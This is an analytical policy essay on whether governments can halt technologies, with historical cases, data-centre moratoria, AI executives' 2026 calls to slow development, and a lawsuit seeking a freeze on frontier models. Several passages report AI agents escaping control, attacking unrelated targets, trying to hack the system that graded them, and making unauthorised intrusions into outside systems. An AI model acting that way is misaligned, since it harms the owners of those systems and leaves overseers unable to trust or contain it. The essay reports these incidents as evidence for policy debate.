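All these halts required someone to decide to stop a technology. American drug law instead keeps a new drug off the market until regulators approve it, largely because of thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957.

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States 60 days after it applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. The company was still waiting in late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA confirmed 17 American cases, some caused by samples the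 company had sent to doctors for testing.

Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, though he had written it mainly to lower prices. It was making slow progress until the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version within three months. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and the drug stayed off the market unless the FDA approved it. The law also allowed the government to suspend an approved drug at once if it posed an imminent hazard.

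The episode fits Birkland's account of focusing events, since a disaster gave an unfinished bill the support it had lacked. It is also a partial exception to the pattern of Congress acting fast mainly when it is spending money, because this law restricted a large private industry. But drug companies had been applying to the FDA since 1938, so Congress had to change only what happened when the agency did not respond to an application. An AI licensing law would have to create the application system itself.

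Such a default can delay useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the flow of new drugs without making them noticeably more effective. Other economists replied that the flow had started to fall before 1962. Regulators face more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a useful one, because the patients who would have benefited from the delayed drug are hard to count.

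### What the halts had in common

| Halt | Licence or public money | Number of actors | Substitutes | Visible harm | Foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly public money | A small field | Other experiments | None | Weak, as foreign laboratories joined |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Public money | One main builder | Slower jets | Noise | Strong |
| California reactors, 1976 | Licence | A few utilities | Other power plants | None from waste | Weak |
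| German reactors, 2011 | Licence | Four companies | Coal, gas, renewables | In Japan | Weak |
| European modified crops, 1998 | Licence | A few seed companies | Ordinary seed | None shown | Strong |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Public money | 21 projects | Other virus research | Laboratory accidents | Some |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Licence | One maker | Other aircraft | 346 deaths | Strong |

In every case, the technology depended on a licence or public money, and people could do without it for a while. Governments stopped several of these technologies because of harm that was distant or only feared, so a halt does not require mass deaths at home.

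Foreign competition did not prevent a halt either. Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner even though it knew Europe was building its own, and Concorde's commercial failure suggests that the United States gave up little. European governments likewise saw little to gain from genetically modified crops. Competition would probably matter more when leaders expect a technology to bring military or economic power.

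How long a halt lasts depends partly on what it would take to end it. The research pauses ended within about three years because safety rules were written, and the MAX flew again because Boeing fixed an identifiable fault. The reactor halts lasted longer because California tied its moratorium to a problem that remains unsolved, and Germany never meant to reopen its plants.

### Data-centre moratoria

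American states and towns are trying to stop the construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI models. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. On 3 November, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, 2026). They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones, and only three of the measures were temporary moratoria.

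State legislatures have found it harder. Fifteen considered moratorium bills in their 2025–26 sessions, according to a briefing for the North Dakota Legislature. Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause data center projects of more than 20 megawatts (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026). Vermont's also passed a moratorium bill. The governors vetoed both bills. Maine's governor supported a moratorium in principle but wanted an exemption for one local project, while Vermont's thought existing rules were enough (ION Analytics, 2026).

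New York got the first statewide pause on permits for large data centres because its governor bypassed the legislature's bill. On 4 June 2026, legislators passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul left it unsigned and on 14 July issued an executive order with a threshold of 50 megawatts. The state's environmental department must hold incomplete applications until another agency finishes a study of data centres' effects (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, and projects that need only local permits can proceed (Foley & Lardner, *new york just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026). On 2 December the legislature's bill had still not reached her. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center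 Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) describes the campaign for it.

Hochul could act quickly because large projects often need a state permit. The order is easy to avoid. The law firm Davis Polk advised clients to consider redesigning their projects to stay below 50 megawatts.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott used the state's control of the electricity grid on 3 August to order an audit of every data centre seeking a connection before any could move forward. Companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and roughly 90% of the new requests came from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who beat him in November, promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes "real protections" (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes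 on data centers*, 2026). Republicans still control the state senate, so ending the moratorium would take a deal between the parties.

Winning candidates for governor in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico promised to stop or pause data center construction, and those in New York and Oregon promised to extend existing pauses (Stock and Thornton, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*, 2026). Thomas counts nine states whose current or incoming governor has imposed or promised a pause (*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, 2026). Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total.

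That figure exaggerates the likely effect on AI. Developers plan far more than they will build, and many of the governors have yet to show how they would impose a pause. Another 56.7 gigawatts is already under construction across the country and is less exposed to a pause. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined projects individually and estimated that local moratoria would delay only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the areas they covered, or 11%. Many moratoria came too late or didn't apply to the site or permit. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The estimate of delays left out the Texas pause and came before the election, so the delay could now be larger. But in August, power shortages and other constraints were holding up more projects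 than moratoria were, as Korolov found in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026).

Some refused projects move elsewhere. In May 2026, planning commissioners in Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a proposed data centre on city land. The next month, the federal government approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. Kump recounts the case in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (2026) and adds that West Virginia exempts certified data centres from local zoning and noise rules. A town can therefore keep a data centre out without reducing the computing power available to AI companies.

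So far, the moratoria have mostly moved or delayed AI infrastructure. If Texas and several other large states kept theirs for years, computing power would probably become scarcer and more expensive, and development would slow somewhat. But a moratorium on construction doesn't forbid training runs in existing buildings, and cheaper training methods would offset part of the shortage. A company could also satisfy most of these governments by paying for its own electricity and using less water, which would not make its models safer. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that such pauses cannot replace oversight of the companies.

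Even so, the politics has changed quickly. Bills to introduce or increase incentives for data centres fell from about 32% of data-centre bills in an earlier review to 11% for the 2026 sessions (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*). This harm is unusually easy to notice because people can see a data centre from the road and read their electricity bills.

### A selected sample

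Comparing famous halts means choosing cases by their outcome. Most licensed products never face a halt, and many technologies with few makers and good substitutes have continued despite public alarm. The features in the table may make a halt possible, but seven successes can't show how often governments halt technologies that have those features. The sample also misses quiet halts, such as projects that companies dropped because they expected a refusal.

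To look beyond the famous examples, the legal scholar Maas compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he warns that many need much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He finds that people have left some strategically promising technologies unbuilt even though many at the time thought them inevitable.

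The list of 160 cases is a useful correction to fatalism, but it seems to mix deliberate restraint with technologies that failed for other reasons. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars, and poor batteries explain that more simply than a decision to hold the technology back. The total number of technologies that have frightened people is also unknown, and so is the rate of restraint. If all 160 cases were genuine, the rate would be 40% out of 400 such technologies, but 1% out of 16,000.

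Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, made a related case in a 2022 essay. Her examples of technologies people have resisted include nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification, geoengineering and strep A vaccines, which she says American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her central complaint, as Matuschak summarises it in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, is that people in AI treat slowing down as impossible or not worth trying.

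Grace's examples refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because many of the technologies had little money behind them. There is no large market for cloned humans, and strep A vaccines would mostly help people in poor countries. Other technologies were halted only in some countries. China, for example, built dozens of nuclear reactors while Germany was closing its own. Professional norms and public disgust were also partly responsible for halts that a reader of Grace's list might credit to governments.

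The effect of a halt on a technology's long-run course depends partly on how many routes lead to that technology. The economist Clancy explains that an early lead, often won by luck, can become self-reinforcing and leave other possibilities unexplored. But if there are few useful options, or people can discover the same regularities in many ways, someone else will probably develop the technology. AI seems closer to the second situation, because several companies in at least two countries have reached similar abilities within months of one another.

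### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI clearly meets only one of the five conditions in the table, a small number of actors. Few companies build the most capable models or the chips those models need, but this condition weakens as training gets cheaper and developers release the weights of strong models.

AI partly meets the condition that substitutes be available. If a halt applied only to models more capable than today's, people could go on using the ones they have, as airlines flew older aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded. Investors who had paid for the next generation would have no substitute, so they would lobby against the halt.

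AI also only partly meets the condition of visible harm. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was alarming, but it killed nobody, and reduced hiring is hard to trace to any one product. Foreign competition is strong, and the governments involved expect far more from AI than Congress expected from a faster airliner.

The largest gap is that AI developers have no general licence or public funding that the government could withdraw. Officials have used existing powers to halt individual AI products. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI improved its privacy notices and added age checks. That order, like the Trump administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to one of its models, restricted a particular product but did not stop the company from training its next one.

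## Whether a halt becomes feasible when the industry asks for one

People often blame slow regulation on companies that lobby against it. If they are right, Congress should act quickly when an industry asks for regulation. Aviation and radio firms asked for it in the 1920s, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. None of the AI executives asked for a halt, so their appeal tests only whether the government would help an industry slow itself down.

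### Aviation and radio

After the First World War, anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. Frequent crashes frightened off passengers, insurers and investors. Manufacturers wanted the government to certify aircraft and license pilots, and Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, said no other industry favoured its own regulation.

The Senate passed an aviation bill in 1922, but the House did not. Members doubted that Congress could regulate flights within a single state, and the debate became tied to a dispute over whether to create a separate air force. In September 1925 a navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, broke up in a storm, killing 14 people, and an army officer publicly accused his superiors of criminal negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation, and it recommended civil regulation. Coolidge signed the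 Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, eight months after the crash and four years after the Senate's first vote.

The firms gained lighted airways built at public expense, one set of federal safety rules for flights between states, and a federal certificate that reassured customers. The Commerce Department had its first rules in force by the end of the year.

Congress took longer to act on radio. A 1912 law required stations to hold a licence, but a court ruled in 1923 that the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not refuse one. Broadcasters and manufacturers asked for stronger federal control at four national conferences Hoover held between 1922 and 1925, but bills to provide it failed. Meanwhile he assigned wavelengths and hours, and most stations cooperated. Then Zenith, a Chicago manufacturer, moved its station to a wavelength he had not assigned. In April 1926 a federal court held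 that he had no power to stop it, and in July he gave up trying. About 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, and many drowned each other out. Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, ten months after the ruling and five years after the first conference.

The act created a commission to decide who could broadcast. The commission gave the best frequencies to well-equipped commercial stations, and the number of stations run by colleges fell by about half within a few years.

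In both cases, the industry's support was not enough to make Congress act quickly. The bills stalled for years until an accident or a court ruling made delay look worse than acting. But car makers, who made a later request, never got their self-driving bill, and the 51 chief executives who asked for a national privacy law in 2019 still do not have one.

Both laws also helped established firms sell more. The Radio Act forced some stations off the air, but they were mostly small ones whose disappearance suited the large broadcasters. Neither case shows how Congress would respond to companies that wanted to grow more slowly.

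### What the AI executives asked for

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most detailed request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote on 12 September 2026 that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One of his two reasons was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

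His second reason was the July escape of OpenAI's agents. They had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei admitted that the damage was minimal and that Anthropic had also had milder incidents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a dire public warning, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

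Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses was the most feasible, tests before release were harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves was harder still.

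Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would admit evaluators too. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that he expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and international methods of deciding when development should "slow or stop". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also agreed that development needed to slow down, though neither published a comparable plan. Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and announced his own AI company less than four months later.

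Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier worked example, waiting was worthwhile only if it was likely enough to reveal the danger in time. Amodei is in effect arguing that this probability has risen, though MIRI's researchers would probably still put it much lower.

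Industry leaders also want different things. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes incremental oversight with a limit on how fast development proceeds.

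Other executives rejected even that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both played down the danger and said each company should look after the safety of its own products.

### How Washington answered

President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" two days after Amodei's essay appeared. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, said Congress had not managed election security or the budget, among other things, and asked why anyone expected it to get AI done.

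Warner's remark is close to Birkland's theory of focusing events and implies that the July escape had not been alarming enough. Scott's remark is a forecast that can help make itself true, since a senator who expects a bill to fail has little reason to work on it.

On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, technology chief executives also urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The UN was unlikely to impose a halt without the president's support, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council decision.

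On 29 September, Trump had many of the executives to lunch at the White House. In a speech that day, he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He then announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

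The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, about as long as the bank rescue of 2008 took. It was quick because nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and its commitments were so modest that Meta and Nvidia could sign alongside the companies that wanted to slow down. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Hoover's radio assignments worked in much the same way until one company ignored them.

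Talks with China produced slightly more than the president's language suggested. Xi Jinping made a state visit in September, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. But by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A hotline might stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, but it would not limit what either country trains.

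The Senate talks had produced no bill by early December, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI Act had become law.

### Whether the companies slowed down

The companies could slow their own work without a law, and their conduct since September has been mixed. By the day of the White House lunch, OpenAI had postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). It had also put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet on the day of the lunch it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

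OpenAI later went further and paused training of its most capable models, saying it would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The pause came after Florida's attorney general, who had sued the company in June, asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That filing may have prompted the pause, although the company was already under pressure from its own incidents. The pause is the nearest thing to a halt in this episode, but it covers only one company, which can end it at any time.

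Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised, and continued with its share sale. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped releasing models. On 17 November the research group Epoch AI published test results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both were newer than the model OpenAI had postponed and any model on sale when Amodei wrote.

It is almost impossible for an outsider to check whether a company meets Altman's standard of moving slower than it otherwise could. Suppose a company releases a model every five months and says it could have released one every four. The public can see only the five-month schedule. Embedded evaluators might be able to check the claim by comparing release dates with the company's internal plans. This is a good argument for the first of Amodei's steps, even if the other two fail.

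Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown harder than a unilateral one because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman said OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for an exemption. Both can be right, because a company may slow its own work but takes a legal risk if it agrees on a pace with its rivals. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

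A willing administration could reduce the antitrust risk fairly quickly, without waiting for Congress, because the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a joint plan.

In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the pace of development. He wants the law mainly to set minimum requirements, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Both positions count against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants a mild federal law to shield it from stricter ones.

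The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which makes its rivals race too. He considers the example "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that a leader has more influence over how others behave. Whether that influence is worth the extra speed depends on how much safer the rivals become, which nobody has yet measured.

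### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November, four non-profits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, filing a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

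California's unfair-competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. The plaintiffs allege five such practices: letting AI systems improve themselves; developing superintelligence or AI as capable as people; and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

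Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also lists incidents that became public after the September appeal, including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

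Dickinson and Thierer argue for relying on existing general law, which they expect to make special restrictions unnecessary. But the plaintiffs in this case are using a general law to seek a stricter restriction than any Congress has seriously considered. A court order would also avoid the filibuster and the president's veto.

Private parties can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the non-profits may well succeed on this point. The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that development itself is unlawful. Statutes forbid breaking into computers, but none forbids building a system as capable as a person. A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs about hacking could order better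 containment and let training continue.

California judges can also refuse to issue an order that would require them to do a regulator's job, and supervising the training of frontier models looks much like that job. Even a successful case could take years. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000 and settled in 2019. A preliminary order could come much sooner, but no judge had ruled by the day after the filing. Any order would bind only the companies in the case.

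The suit may have an unwelcome side effect. If plaintiffs can use executives' warnings against them, company lawyers will advise the executives to stop giving any.

### Lag and refusal

Before the September appeal, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The president answered the appeal within two days, so the comparison fits Congress better than it fits him.

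Lack of time and the election are both forms of lag. The House planned to be in recess for about half of the twelve weeks from 12 September to 5 December, and the Senate negotiators were waiting for the election. Neither fact shows that members oppose a law. Johnson's case is less clear, because he also objected to regulation on principle, and the lack of time may have let him avoid a fight.

Trump's opposition is a refusal rather than a result of institutional lag. He said what he would not do, and a faster Congress would only have sent him a bill to veto sooner. He has left some room for regulation, since the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" and Swenson reports that he has expressed openness to more guardrails.

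Rivalry with China is mostly a reason for that refusal. It is a serious reason, but Trump weakened it by saying that the United States was "leading by a lot", since a country with a big lead can lose some of it and stay ahead. The rivalry would count as a separate cause if American leaders had tried to negotiate limits and China had turned them down. Trump rejected joint safety work, so China's willingness to accept limits remains untested.

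Distrust of the companies' motives is the hardest to classify as refusal or lag. Amodei mentions that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that would favour it, and the history of the Radio Act shows why people might worry. A legislator who rejects the companies' proposal out of distrust is refusing, while one who spends months rewriting it so that it does not favour them is causing lag, possibly the useful kind. Distrust explains little about Trump, who was content to let the same companies police themselves.

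Twelve weeks without a law is weak evidence that Congress will never pass one. Suppose a Congress willing to pass a strong AI law would take two years on average, with the same chance of acting each week. There is about an 89% chance that it would have passed nothing after twelve weeks, while a Congress that would never pass such a law is certain to have passed nothing. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability of a willing Congress at about 47% (0.89 ÷ 1.89), down from 50%. Congress took ten months to pass the Radio Act after the Zenith ruling, and at twelve weeks it would also have looked paralyzed.

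The open refusals are stronger evidence than the lack of scheduled action, but they come from particular politicians. Republicans lose control of the House in January 2027, and Trump's term ends two years later. Even a much longer record might not settle whether a halt is possible, because the executives have asked the government to help them slow down but have said they do not want to be forced to stop.
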